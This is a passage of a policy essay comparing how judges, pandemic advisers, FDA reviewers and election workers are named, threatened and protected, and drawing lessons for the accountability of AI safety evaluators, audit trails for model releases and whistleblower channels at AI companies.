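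Faceless judges tried Víctor Polay Campos, a leader of Túpac Amaru, inside a remote prison and sentenced him to life. In *Polay Campos v. Peru* (1997), the UN Human Rights Committee found the trial unfair. It held that a court "must be, and be seen to be, independent and impartial", and that faceless judges could not meet that standard because some of them might be members of the armed forces. The system also excluded the public and made it harder for him to prepare a defence.

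The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), which concerned four Chileans whom a military court had sentenced to life for treason. Defendants who do not know who the judge is cannot assess the judge's competence or object to a judge with a personal interest in the case. Peruvian law made this worse by barring challenges to the judges. The Court ordered a new trial.

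Both cases had other serious defects besides anonymity, including military judges and restrictions on defence lawyers, so they do not prove that anonymity alone makes every trial unfair. But the reasoning about conflicts of interest would apply even if the judge were a civilian and the trial otherwise fair, because a defendant who does not know the judge's name cannot check for conflicts.

France can withhold judges' names from people who read rulings online, but not from the people in the case. A 2019 law provides for the free online publication of court rulings. It requires courts to remove details that identify judges and clerks from the published version if disclosing them would threaten the safety or privacy of the judges, the clerks, or people close to them. The president of the court decides when this applies. The parties still receive the full ruling with the judge's name on it, so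 they can object to a judge with a conflict of interest.

The same law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse, compare or predict how they decide. This goes well beyond protecting judges' safety. Someone could be prosecuted for a study showing that one judge sends far more people to prison than colleagues do on similar facts, even if the study threatens nobody. Such comparisons are among the main things a public record of names makes possible.

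### What AI companies lack

France can reasonably hide a judge's name from the public because readers still get the ruling and its reasons. AI companies rarely publish their reasons for releasing a model. If the company in the imagined case withheld both the safety lead's name and the memo, outsiders would have only the announcement to judge.

A higher court can also correct a bad ruling without punishing the judge who made it. Nobody outside an AI company can ordinarily reverse a decision to release a model, and if the company has let people download the model, it cannot take it back either. Holding the decision-maker personally responsible therefore matters more in AI than in the courts, and is easier if at least a regulator knows who that person is.

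Litigants have a right to know who their judge is and to object, but the people whom an AI model might harm have no similar right to question the independence of the evaluator who tested it. The closest equivalent to France's arrangement would be to give the evaluator's name to a regulator required to look for conflicts of interest. Without such a regulator, withholding the name from the public would leave the evaluator as unchecked as Peru's faceless judges, though with far less power over anyone's liberty.

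Federal judges also hold office for life, so a president who dislikes a ruling cannot dismiss the judge. A company can dismiss its safety lead, and can do so with less public notice if the lead has asked to stay unnamed, though anonymity also makes the lead harder to threaten.

Taking home addresses offline does not depend on appeals, published reasons or job security. The public would lose as little from removing an AI evaluator's address as from removing a judge's. But Congress wrote the Anderl Act for judges, and it gives evaluators no right to make data brokers remove anything.

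## Public health officials and scientific advisers

Unlike judges, who are blamed for their own rulings, scientists and health officials were often blamed during the covid-19 pandemic for decisions that politicians had made. A government that closed businesses had to choose who would explain the closures in public, who would advise on them and who would be legally responsible for them. In Britain, ministers were legally responsible, a committee of scientists advised them, and the two most senior advisers stood beside ministers at televised briefings. In some American counties, one health officer did all three jobs.

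### Local health officials in the United States

Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, studied the period from March 2020 to January 2021. They surveyed all 2,430 local health departments known to their national association, and 583 replied. They also compiled 256 cases of state and local health officials who had left their posts or come close to leaving. They started from a list by journalists at Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press, then searched local news, board minutes and social media for the circumstances of each case.

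In the survey, 335 departments (57%) reported harassment of their leaders, their staff or the department as a whole. Abuse on social media was the most common form, but 55 departments reported threats to the safety of a leader or a leader's family, and 42 said someone had doxxed a leader. Only 24% of departments replied, so the true share could range from 14%, if none of the others experienced harassment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but harassed officials may have been more eager to reply than others, or too overwhelmed to reply.

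Of the 256 officials, 222 left, and Ward and colleagues found reports of harassment in 80 of those cases (36%). Harassment did not necessarily cause those 80 departures. In the survey, 43% of departments reported harassment aimed at their leaders, so it seems to have been at least as common among health leaders in general as among those who left. The comparison is rough, because journalists may miss abuse that an official would mention in a survey. Of the 30 listed officials who had received direct threats to themselves or their families, 10 left. That is not a resignation rate for threatened officials, because those who stayed were listed only if it became known that they had nearly left.

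*Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, a study of newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023, counts 28 cases in which officials resigned rather than face more harassment. Articles about harassment cannot show how many harassed officials kept working. Ward and colleagues also warn against treating threats as the main explanation for the departures, since officials described exhaustion, underfunding and politicians who ignored their expertise as well.

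Several officials, particularly in rural areas, had become the public face of policies they did not always have the authority to decide. Their neighbours knew them and had trusted them before the pandemic. Less visible staff were harassed too. In surveys, about 40% of public health leaders and 23% of public health workers overall reported harassment. In CIDRAP's *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*, Jeff Duchin, a health official in the Seattle area, said that the county sheriff had given him good support and that frontline workers "took a lot of abuse".

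In *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials*, Topazian, McGinty and colleagues (2022) asked 1,086 American adults whether people were justified in harassing or threatening health officials who closed businesses. Between November 2020 and the summer of 2021, the share who thought harassment was justified rose from 20% to 25%, and the share who thought threats were justified rose from 15% to 21%. These figures count anyone who answered "a moderate amount" or more on a five-point scale. Part of the rise may come from a change in wording, because the second survey put the questions in the past tense after most closures had ended. Even among people who trusted science a lot, the share who thought threats were justified roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%.

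In the same survey in November 2020, 193 of the 218 respondents who thought it justified to harass health officials thought the same about politicians who fail to do what is best for the country. Topazian and colleagues suggest that some people may have confused the two groups or seen health officials' decisions as political. Explaining that a health officer only gives advice may therefore protect the officer less than hoped.

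### Scientists who spoke to the media

In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed researchers who had talked to the media about covid. Of the 321 who replied, 15% had received death threats, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and six had been physically attacked, according to *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021). Van Noorden, Nature's features editor, pointed out that the respondents had selected themselves. Nature and several science media centres emailed experts, and those who had been threatened had more reason to reply.

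The journal Science later surveyed covid researchers more broadly, and 38% of the 510 who replied reported at least one type of attack. In Nature's survey, 81% reported at least occasional personal attacks, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The gap is consistent with the idea that speaking in public attracts abuse, but the two surveys may have counted attacks differently. Reporters also tend to call scientists who work on controversial questions, and those scientists might have received more abuse anyway. Science found particularly strong links between harassment and taking a public position on a disputed subject, such as whether the drug ivermectin treats covid.

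BBC News' *Covid* reported that almost half of the scientists harassed on their own social media accounts had not told their employer. An AI company that counted only the threats its staff reported would likewise miss many. The scientists harassed most often were also the most likely to say that the harassment had affected their willingness to give interviews.

In one of the two best-known cases, a man assaulted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a park. In the other, Marc Van Ranst, a leading Belgian virologist, moved to a safe house after a trained sniper with far-right views threatened to kill health professionals.

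### Britain's unnamed advisers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government during national emergencies but has no power to make decisions. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired most of its covid meetings, with Whitty as co-chair. The group met 105 times in about two years. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, testified that almost 200 academics gave their time for free (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023*, 2023).

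At first the government would not name the members of SAGE. Vallance (2020) defended this in *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups*, a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Vallance cited advice from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, and wrote that secrecy helped to protect members' personal security and shielded them from lobbying. The letter gave only the members' fields of expertise and the size of each expert group. Members were free to identify themselves, and Vallance promised to publish the names, with permission, once the emergency was over.

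The security argument was weak. Whitty told MPs that the advice reflected SAGE's role in other emergencies, some of them matters of national security. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) concluded that the advice should not have delayed publication by over three months. The committee also found that the government had hidden names that used to be public. In 2019 a government website listed the members of the expert group on modelling, but by late March 2020 the list was gone. Removing it could have protected the modellers only from people who did not already know who they were.

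Secrecy also made it harder to check who was influencing the advice. On 24 April 2020 the Guardian published the names of 23 people who had attended SAGE. Public health specialists then disputed Vallance's assurance that their field was adequately represented, according to *Covid-19* (2020), a BMJ news report. They could have raised the question with only a list of members' fields, but the names let them judge how much public health experience each member had. The Guardian also revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, defended the secrecy on the grounds that members might face "pressure, undue influence", according to Civil Service World's *Calls to publish SAGE attendee list rejected*, but it had also kept the public from knowing that a political adviser was attending.

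It is harder to say how much this lack of openness damaged trust. A group of scientists set up a rival committee partly out of concern about transparency, according to Independent SAGE's *Statement On The House Of Commons Report*. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020) found that a lack of transparency and muddled communication had at times undermined public understanding of decisions. Yet the Commons committee found that overall trust in science remained high. The damage is clearest among MPs, journalists and other scientists, who were best placed to question the advice. In July 2020 Vallance told the House of Lords that it was "definitely a mistake" not to have been more open from the start, as Research Professional News reported in *Questions raised over transparency and next steps for Scientific Advisory Group*.

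The government published a list of participants on 4 May 2020, after asking each of them for permission. It named 50 members of the main group and left out two who asked not to be named (Horti, 2020, *Government publishes names of scientists in advisory group*). The government also withheld the names of junior officials. The Commons committee agreed with this but wanted the government to publish their job titles and departments, and to name senior civil servants and political advisers. That rule would have disclosed Cummings's attendance while keeping a note-taker's name private.

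When the list appeared, Michael Head, a global health researcher, told the Science Media Centre that it was good to see the names but that lobbying, criticism and threats would now inevitably follow. Members later needed counselling and security advice. openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told* reports that Wainwright told the inquiry it had been right to publish SAGE's papers and minutes, but that doing so had led to more abuse because the government did not publish the other advice it was receiving. The unpublished advice included what economists had told ministers.

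Ministers may have made this worse by repeating that they were "following the science". The inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), concludes that the slogan and the failure to publish economic and social advice gave the misleading impression that decisions rested on SAGE's advice alone, and that this may have contributed to the threats and abuse. The inquiry was right to be tentative, because nobody compared the abuse before and after publication, and the names, the minutes and the members' television appearances all reached the public within a few months. The explanation is still plausible. In the four steps from a published role to an attack, the list made it easier to learn a member's name, and the slogan gave more people a reason to blame everyone on the list.

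Researchers at Liverpool and Oxford universities interviewed advisers and told the Commons committee that some had begun to fear ministers were shifting accountability for hard decisions onto them. One top government adviser had asked what the prime minister should say and written down the answers, even details such as "you can't go to the pub". The committee was satisfied that advising and deciding had mostly stayed separate. In a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), one party argued that once people understand this distinction, there is no real argument against publishing SAGE's minutes and evidence. That seems right about accountability, but advisers' safety depends on whether angry people understand the distinction too, and Topazian's survey suggests that many do not.

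The UK Government (2026) has since responded to the inquiry's recommendations. SAGE participants now receive advice on personal and online security and can use a wellbeing service, and the government will update their terms by 2027. Its response on the cause that Wainwright identified was vaguer. The inquiry wanted the government to publish economic and social advice as routinely as scientific advice, with exceptions for personal safety and a few other reasons. The government agreed that clear communication was important and promised to keep its guidance under review. Scientists could therefore still be the only advisers whose work the public can read in the next emergency, even if they have better security advice.

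### The FDA's unnamed reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has withheld experts' names for much longer. It approved mifepristone, an abortion pill, in 2000, after a decade in which extremists had murdered abortion doctors and bombed clinics. The FDA's commissioner, Jane Henney, announced the decision, and the agency released its scientific reviews with the reviewers' names blacked out. This is role disclosure, because outsiders can read the reasons and see that the agency's medical staff wrote them.

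Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, sued for the names. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the FDA keep them secret, finding that the risk of abortion-related violence outweighed the public's interest in knowing them. Since 2007, federal law has set a rule closer to SAGE's for drugs with a new active ingredient, requiring the FDA to publish the names of staff who took part in the approval, if they consent.

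If the names are withheld, a critic cannot check whether a reviewer once worked for the manufacturer or has campaigned for or against abortion, and cannot compare the reviewer's judgements on this drug and others. Secrecy can also make people suspect that the agency has something to hide. The FDA can check for conflicts of interest itself, but people who distrust the agency will not accept its word. An outside inspector could do the check and publish the result, as with the spouses of company directors.

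Opponents did not need the reviewers' names to challenge the decision. Doctors opposed to abortion sued in 2022 to overturn the pill's approval, relying heavily on the FDA's published reviews. The Supreme Court rejected the case in 2024 because the doctors lacked legal standing, which was unrelated to the missing names. ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026) reports that the FDA's new review of the pill's safety will run into 2027. Supporters of abortion rights may want to know who the reviewers are, in case politicians influenced who was chosen. Naming the senior official who signs the conclusions would give both sides someone to question without exposing the scientists who prepare them.

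### The shooting at the CDC

Withholding names did not protect staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, from an attack on 8 August 2025. A man fired more than 180 shots at its Atlanta headquarters and killed a police officer, David Rose. The bullets broke about 150 windows, and employees had to shelter inside, but none were hit. Investigators said the gunman, who died at the scene, had blamed a covid vaccine for his depression.

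There is no sign that the man who attacked the CDC was looking for a particular scientist. The CDC had recommended covid vaccines, but the FDA had authorised them, and states and employers had required some people to take them. He may have chosen the CDC because he associated it with vaccines, or because he lived in an Atlanta suburb. The Associated Press reported that the agency's security office later asked staff to scrape old CDC parking decals off their cars. OpenAI's security team similarly advised staff to take off their badges.

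As with the alleged threat at OpenAI's headquarters, the danger was to anyone who happened to be there. Guards, stronger windows and controlled entrances can reduce that danger without making an institution less accountable.

### Keeping the three roles apart

British ministers were legally responsible for pandemic rules, and the most senior had police protection. The unpaid academics who advised them had neither, but they faced some of the anger about the rules. This also weakened accountability, because an epidemiologist could explain how a lockdown would affect infections but not why ministers thought the economic cost acceptable, and ministers could deflect hard questions to the scientists. The problem was sometimes worse in American counties, because the person on the local news might have advised on a rule without having the power to make or lift it.

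Keeping experts out of public view altogether would have been a mistake. The Commons committee thought the public had benefited from hearing scientists directly. Vallance told MPs that if ministers did something the scientists had firmly advised against, the scientists would say so publicly. They could not do that if only ministers were allowed to speak. It would be better for a few willing experts, with security that matches their public exposure, to explain the advice, and for whoever made the decision to defend it and say what else they had considered.

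In the imagined AI company, the chief executive might tell reporters that the safety team had reviewed the model before its release. This would be true, but, much like "following the science", it would lead most people to assume that the team had approved the release. If the model then harmed somebody, strangers could blame the safety lead, who had advised delay. The company could prevent this by publishing the safety lead's advice, the commercial reasons against following it, and the fact that the chief executive made the decision.

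OpenAI's August 2026 statement created a similar risk for Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Because the company did not say whether Jain could stop a release, a stranger angry about its next model could easily blame Jain for a decision the chief executive made.

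## Election workers

Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss had even less power than the scientists whom people blamed for lockdowns. They processed ballots in Atlanta in November 2020 and had no say over the election's rules. Freeman was a temporary worker, and Moss, her daughter, had a permanent job in Fulton County's elections office.

### Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss

On election night the two women worked at State Farm Arena, where security cameras recorded the count. Late in the evening the staff began to pack up, believing they had finished, and the party observers and reporters left. Managers then told the staff to keep counting, and they did so for a time without party observers.

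On 3 December, lawyers working for Donald Trump played part of the footage to Georgia state senators. They claimed it showed workers sending the observers away and pulling out suitcases of hidden ballots. Freeman had worked that night in a shirt with her business name, Lady Ruby, on it, and a website published her full name within about a day. A week later Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, told state representatives that the women had passed USB drives between them. Moss later testified that the item her mother handed her was a ginger mint. In January, Trump named Freeman 18 times in a phone call with Georgia's secretary of state.

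Strangers sent both women racist abuse and threats. Some went to the home of Moss's grandmother and tried to push their way in to make a "citizen's arrest". On the FBI's advice, Freeman left home for about two months. Moss eventually left her job and told a congressional committee in June 2022 that none of the permanent election staff in the footage still worked there.

Lawyers had endangered the women by showing an excerpt of the recording. Georgia investigators, working with the FBI, interviewed witnesses and watched the whole recording, which helped to clear them. Their final report, released in June 2023, found that the fraud claims had "no merit". The supposed suitcases were ordinary ballot containers, which staff had put under a table while observers were still in the room. An online confession in Freeman's name was fake.

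Freeman and Moss sued Giuliani for defamation in 2021. Judge Beryl Howell held him liable by default in August 2023 because he had failed to hand over evidence, so the jury decided only how much he owed. That December it awarded the women about $148 million, including $75 million as punishment. Giuliani filed for bankruptcy within days. The two sides settled in January 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and he kept his homes.

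The verdict punished the most prominent accuser, but it came three years after the threats began and did nothing about the strangers who sent them. It would also be a poor model for protecting AI staff, because defamation law covers only false statements. An evaluator who received threats after a company truthfully published their name would have no defamation claim.

### Threats to local election officials

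The Brennan Center has surveyed the officials who run local elections every year since 2021. According to the Texas television station KVIA, only 233 of the more than 11,100 officials invited completed the first survey. The later ones are larger:

| Survey | Replies | Threatened, harassed or abused | Threatened | Worried about threats to family | Unlikely to keep serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
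| 2022 | 596 | Not asked | 17% | 21% | 20%, by 2024 |
| 2023 | 852 | 30% | 11% | 15% | 11%, by 2024 |
| 2024 | 735 | 36% | 14% | 27% | 21%, by 2026 |
| 2025 | 858 | 38% | – | 26% | – |
| 2026 | 834 | 32% | 14% | – | – |

A dash means the survey's main findings include no figure. The 2024 row uses the numbers the Brennan Center published after correcting a weighting error.

The share of officials who reported any mistreatment fell by six points in the newest survey, more than sampling error would easily explain. But the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024) asked whether people had *ever* been threatened, harassed or abused because of their job. If the later surveys kept that wording, the share can fall when newcomers replace mistreated officials who leave, even if abuse continues at the same rate. The share who had been threatened was 14% in both 2024 and 2026.

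Local election officials' worry about their families dipped in 2023, a year without national elections, but not in 2025. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 52% of officials worried about their colleagues' safety and 23% worried about being assaulted at home or at work. Both figures were almost the same as two years earlier.

The figures on leaving vary partly because the surveys asked officials about different elections. In 2022 and 2024, the election was about two years away, and 20% and 21% of officials, respectively, said they were unlikely to stay. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2022) asked that 20% for their main reasons, and 33% chose political leaders' attacks on a system they knew to be fair, 30% chose stress and 29% chose retirement.

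Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited in 2026 replied. The Brennan Center weights its results by region and size of jurisdiction, but that cannot correct the results if officials who have been threatened are more likely to reply. The surveys also go only to the officials in charge, so they leave out temporary staff like Freeman.

The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 65% of election officials who had been threatened were threatened in person, most commonly at their offices. That is about 9% of all officials, although Henry (2026), in *Protecting Those Who Protect Our Elections*, gives 65% as the share of all officials threatened in person. Hiding a home address doesn't prevent threats at the office. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), more than one in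 six officials said that members of the public had filmed them or their staff at work. A visitor's video of routine work could be misused in the same way that lawyers misused security footage against Freeman and Moss.

### How much turnover threats explain

Threats have driven election officials out in some places. In August 2022 the entire election staff of Gillespie County, Texas, resigned after people stalked and threatened some of them, according to the Brennan Center's *Poll of Election Officials Shows High Turnover Amid Safety Threats*. National records suggest that officials are leaving more gradually across the country as a whole.

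For *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024* (2024), Ferrer, Thompson and Orey collected the names of 18,644 chief election officials in 6,290 counties and municipalities. The share of places with a different official from four years before was 28% in 2004, 34% in 2020 and 39% in 2022. Based on the trend before 2020, they would have expected about 35% in 2022, so there were roughly 250 more departures nationwide than expected. States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025) reported an updated figure of 40.9% for 2024. Nearly half of the 13-point rise from 2004 to 2024 had happened by 2020.

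The rise since 2020 is concentrated in large jurisdictions, where turnover had been stable at around 35% and then reached 46% in 2022. Officials there also report more abuse than those in small ones. In a separate 2022 survey that Ferrer and colleagues cite, 67% of officials serving more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, abuse or threats, compared with 20% of those serving fewer than 25,000. But when Ferrer and colleagues matched survey answers to departures in each jurisdiction, turnover was similar whether officials reported more harassment or less. They warned that the survey wasn't designed to answer this question. Current officials may also know little about why their predecessors left. More complicated work and an ageing workforce could explain much of the long-term rise.

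Parks (2025), in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*, reported that close to 60% of the people who replaced departing chief election officials had already worked in elections. AI companies and new regulators may find it harder to replace a safety specialist, because far fewer people have done the work.

### Prosecutions and state laws

The Justice Department set up an Election Threats Task Force in 2021. By the end of 2024, it had received reports of over 2,000 threats, begun more than 100 investigations and brought 21 prosecutions, according to Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. That is about one prosecution for every 100 reported threats. American law protects much abusive speech and senders often hide their identity, so the low rate does not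 show that prosecutors were idle. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2023), only a third of respondents had heard of the task force, and only six had tried to contact it.

The task force now appears to be dormant. Nikki Fisher, Oregon's former chief election security officer, told the Guardian that it had brought no new cases. When the newspaper asked about the task force's status, the Justice Department did not answer and instead pointed to indictments of foreign nationals for election fraud. In June, *The Justice Department Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps* (Pagliery, 2026) reported that the department had also cancelled election training for prosecutors and FBI agents and deleted its 281-page guide to election offences.

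State law therefore matters more than it did. In 2022, Colorado made it a crime to threaten election officials or to publish their personal details in a way that endangers them, and let them ask for those details to be removed from government websites. That year Oregon also made it an offence to harass election workers and allowed them to keep their home addresses out of public records. California opened its confidential address scheme to election workers who face threats. These laws resemble those that protect judges' addresses, but some also cover junior staff.

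It is not known whether such laws reduce threats. In the 2024 survey, 16% of officials said their state had passed a law to protect election workers, and 74% of those said it had made them and their staff feel safer. When asked about extra public money, 86% said it had made them feel safer, although fewer than 100 people answered that question.

### The elections of November 2026

In the weeks before the midterm elections, some of the pressure on officials came from the federal government. The administration threatened to prosecute officials who did not reject ballots from people it had identified as likely noncitizens (Fifield and Elkind, 2026, *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*). A federal judge said that threats against election workers "must stop", and the Justice Department sent new warnings of prosecution the next day (Raw Story, 2026, *'Meant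 to intimidate'*). These warnings closely fit the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, since the threatened punishment depended on how the official decided.

Election Day was mostly routine. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) describes floods, administrative mistakes and a programming error that disrupted the count in Westchester County, New York, while people there kept voting. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Equipment failures in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering.

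A quiet election day is limited evidence about threats to staff. The accusations against Freeman and Moss began a month after the vote, when the losing side was looking for someone to blame.

### Checking the count without knowing the counters

In Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026), Pamela Smith, who runs the election security group, credited paper ballots and advance planning for the smooth election day. She said officials still had to reconcile their records and audit the results. Together with observers, mixed-party teams and custody logs, these checks let outsiders test a result without having to trust each worker.

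Voters sign in at the polling place, and when voting ends the staff compare the number of signatures with the number of ballots. If 812 people signed in and the box holds 815 ballots, something has gone wrong, whoever was on duty. Where the rules require mixed-party teams, people from different parties handle the ballots together, so tampering would require cooperation between people who want opposite results. The staff lock the ballots in a container with a numbered seal, and each time the container moves, they log the seal number, the time and their own names. If a seal breaks, officials can use the log to find out when it happened and which people a court should question. Party observers watch the work and can object while mistakes can still be fixed.

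An audit then compares the machines' result with the paper ballots. In BRAVO, a method Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the machines gave the winner 55% of the votes in a two-candidate race. The auditors multiply the score by 1.1 for each ballot marked for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot marked for the loser. These multipliers are twice the candidates' reported shares. The auditors confirm the result if the score reaches 20, and otherwise count every ballot by hand.

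If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is

(1.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner really lost, the chance is smaller still. A wrong result therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. When the winner really has 55%, auditors need about 600 ballots on average. At 51% they need about 15,000.

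A hand count can check an election result without anyone knowing who fed the scanner. Georgia had already counted all of its roughly five million presidential ballots by hand two weeks before lawyers showed senators the footage from the arena. If Freeman and Moss had scanned the same ballots several times, as their accusers claimed, the machine total would have been well above the number of paper ballots, but the hand count confirmed the result.

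The hand count did not protect the two women, because the people who threatened them either did not know about it or did not believe it. The process had also lapsed, because counting went on for a period with no party observers present. If observers had been there throughout, it would have been much harder to claim that workers had sent them away. Good checks remove the honest reasons for wanting a worker's name, but they don't stop people who have already decided that the worker is guilty.

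### Which AI decisions could be checked this way

Test results are the closest equivalent to ballots. Suppose a company reports that its model gave dangerous help in 2 of 1,000 attempts. If it keeps all the transcripts, an outside assessor can regrade a random sample. If the company misgraded 1% of the transcripts, a sample of 300 would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The assessor could also rerun the tests. Neither check requires the original evaluator's name.

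The assessor must also know that the transcripts came from the model the company released. An audit trail can serve the same purpose as the seals and custody logs. The company can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and file it with a regulator on the day of the tests. It can log every later change and require two people to approve each one. The log would contain names, but only investigators would need to see them.

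A release committee can record its votes too. The company could publish the date, the evidence the committee saw and the tally, which would show whether the committee met before the launch and whether the chief executive overruled it. In a small committee, though, the tally can reveal how individuals voted. If the members are publicly known, a unanimous vote exposes all of them, and a four-to-one vote could lead people to hunt for the dissenter. In those cases the company could publish only the outcome and give the individual votes to a regulator.

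Mixed-party teams are harder for AI companies to copy, because everyone on a company's staff may gain from a launch. Outside assessors, such as the four groups OpenAI brought in, are the nearest substitute. But OpenAI chose those groups itself, whereas political parties choose their own election observers.

Auditors cannot check other decisions against a correct answer. Election law establishes in advance that the candidate with more votes wins, but no count can determine whether it is acceptable for a model to give dangerous help in 2 of 1,000 attempts. In the imagined case, the logs could prove that the safety lead's memo reached the chief executive before the release, but not whether overruling the safety lead was reasonable, so the chief executive has to explain that choice in person.

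Choosing the tests also takes judgement. An evaluator can run every test correctly and still leave out the one that would have revealed the fault. Outside experts can criticise that choice if the company publishes the list of tests and the reasons for it. A senior executive who approved the list can answer for the omission, and the evaluator who drew it up can stay unnamed.

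## Reporting wrongdoing inside AI companies without being exposed

Outside experts can criticise a list of tests only if the list is complete. Suppose a manager at the imagined company removes a failed test before the company publishes the list. The evaluator who ran the test may be the only other person who knows. Holding the manager to account then depends on the evaluator speaking up, which is more likely if the manager cannot find out who spoke.

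In an open report, the person reporting wrongdoing gives their name. In a confidential report, the receiver knows who that person is and must protect their identity. The receiver of an anonymous report does not know who made it. With verified anonymity, a trusted party such as a lawyer or journalist confirms that the unnamed person works at the company.

| Type of report | Credibility | Follow-up questions | Legal protection |
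|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can check the reporter's job and motives | Easy | Easiest to show that the employer knew who reported |
| Confidential | The receiver can check them | Easy | Strong if the law covers the receiver, who can confirm who reported |
| Anonymous | Rests on the evidence in the report | Need a two-way inbox | Often the same rights, but the reporter must prove they wrote the report |
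| Verified anonymity | The verifier vouches for the reporter's job | Go through the verifier | Depends on whether the law covers telling the verifier |

Anonymity protects an evaluator well until the company starts to suspect them. Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers from punishing people for reporting, so an evaluator fired on a hunch has to show that they wrote the report and that the company thought they did. Keeping the login details for the anonymous inbox they used would help prove they wrote it. But suing usually makes the evaluator's name public. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) describes one such lawsuit, by an engineer who says xAI fired him after he raised concerns about the safety of its chatbot, Grok.

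### One report from start to finish

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes in unusual detail what happens to a report. An employee can write anonymously to an "Integrity Line" that the compliance team manages, and the team can reply without learning who the employee is.

OpenAI's response depends on how the evaluator describes the problem. If the evaluator reports that a manager deliberately broke safety rules, OpenAI treats it as misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns a team to collect documents and interview the people involved. The investigator then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The evaluator should get an update within 30 days.

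If the report says only that the tests were too weak, OpenAI treats it as a safety concern and does not open a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the internal advisory group on safeguards, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The safety lead in the imagined case would probably gain little from this process, because the chief executive had seen the memo and was entitled to overrule it.

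In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative is a non-profit that advises insiders and campaigns for stronger protections. Reports reach someone with the power to act, but Jared Kaplan, who held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, is also a co-founder with a large interest in the company's success.

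The contents of a report can identify the evaluator who wrote it, even if software hides their name. Suppose the report quotes a file, and access logs show that 40 of the company's 5,000 employees have opened it. Ten of the 40 tested the model, and three of those ten attended a meeting that the report describes. Anyone who sees the report and the logs has a one in three chance of guessing who wrote it. If one of the three objected aloud at the meeting, the manager may punish that person, even if someone else wrote the report.

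Investigators can make this harder by requesting records for several models and interviewing the whole team, including the reporter. Companies can also use AI to narrow the list of suspects. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a case in which OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, then used news articles to find out who had access to leaked information. That search was for leaks to the press, not reports to the Integrity Line. But OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, so an evaluator who reports a problem, gets nowhere and goes to a newspaper could be investigated too.

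Most insiders report inside the company first, which seems to be the riskier choice. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. People who had first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021 and for 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

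(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

### California's protections

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers (FindLaw reproduces the text). These "covered employees" can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporter every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. The evaluator's finding should therefore reach the board even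 if the compliance team thinks it unimportant.

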